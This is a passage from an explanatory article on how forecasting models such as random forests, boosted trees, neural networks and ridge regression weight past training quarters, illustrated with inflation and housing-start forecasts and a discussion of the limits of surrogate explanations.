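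They calculate the forest's weights by counting and the boosted model's with AXIL. For a neural network, they freeze every layer except the last and fit a ridge regression from the last layer's inputs to the labels. They choose the penalty so that the regression's forecasts match the network's as closely as possible, and report a match of more than 99%.

The resulting weights are exact for the ridge regression, but it is less certain that they describe the network. They leave out the labels' effect on the earlier layers, and two models can make the same predictions with different weights, as the one-split trees trained on four and on two examples did.

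The table describes the weights in two inflation forecasts, for the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2022. Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight on the top 5% of quarters.

| Model | Concentration, 2020 | Concentration, 2022 | Sum of weights, 2020 | Sum of negative weights, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 49% | 36% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random forest | 51% | 33% | 1.00 | 0 |
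| Neural network | 35% | 21% | 3.18 | −0.13 |
| Ridge regression | 16% | 13% | 1.00 | −5.27 |

The boosted model's negative weights are too small to appear in the table, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute to small learning rates.

Inflation in the 2020 quarter was 4.5%, but all the models forecast less, some as little as −5%. The weights show that the models treated the pandemic as a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, when inflation fell sharply. The network's weights summed to more than three, which amplified the error. Ridge regression also put negative weight on the high inflation of the late 1970s, which pushed its forecast down further.

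For 2022, when inflation peaked, the boosted model and the network both put a lot of weight on the oil shocks of the 1970s. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst could have removed the implausible analogies from the 2020 forecasts, so that two of them no longer predicted deflation, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Removing a past quarter's contribution produces a new forecast, and they don't test whether such edits generally improve accuracy.

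*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) applies AXIL to a boosted model that alternates between trees and small linear corrections, so each weight splits into a tree part and a linear part. In the prediction of housing starts for the third quarter of 2022, after a steep rise in mortgage rates, the previous quarter had the most weight, mainly through the trees. The first quarter of 1981, another period of rapidly rising rates, had the second most, almost entirely through the linear part. Quarters around 1983 had negative weight, when the situation was the reverse of 2022 and housing starts had rebounded by about 60% as rates fell.

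The 2007–08 housing crash had almost no weight. Goulet Coulombe finds this sensible because bad loans rather than high interest rates caused that crash. The weights show which quarters mattered, but the economic explanation is his own, and he chose the paper's three forecasts because they covered interesting episodes. A reader could probably find a plausible story for many other sets of quarters. It is also unclear how much the weights would change if the data were slightly different. The 2026 talk lists confidence bands for the weights as future work.

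### A forest fitted to a neural network

Another way to get weights for a neural network is to grow a forest on the network's outputs, as MAPLE does when it explains another model. The forest's predictions are exact weighted averages of those outputs. But the weights describe how the forest makes its predictions, and they can be wrong for the network even where the two models' predictions are identical.

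The simplest network, a single linear layer, is an ordinary regression line once it has been trained to the lowest possible squared error. If its training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, its prediction at 1 has weights of −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6 on the three labels. A fully grown forest without bootstrapping, fitted to the line's outputs, reproduces all three outputs exactly. At 1, it puts all its weight on the example at 1. If we raise the label at 0 by 3 and retrain the network, its prediction at 1 rises by 1, but the forest's weights imply no change.

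Growing the forest on more of the network's outputs could bring its predictions closer to the network's, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because two networks that learned the same function from different data would still get the same forest and the same weights.

TREX's results suggest how large the error can be. TREX also reads its weights from a surrogate, although it uses a kernel model to explain boosted trees. Those weights have an average correlation of 0.67 with the exact ones, which is well above zero but too low to trust the weight given to any one training label. A forest fitted to a network can still find training inputs that the network treats alike. To learn how the network depends on its own labels, an analyst would need a method that uses the network's training or its internal layers, such as the Jacobian, the telescoping approximation or the ridge regression on the last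 layer.
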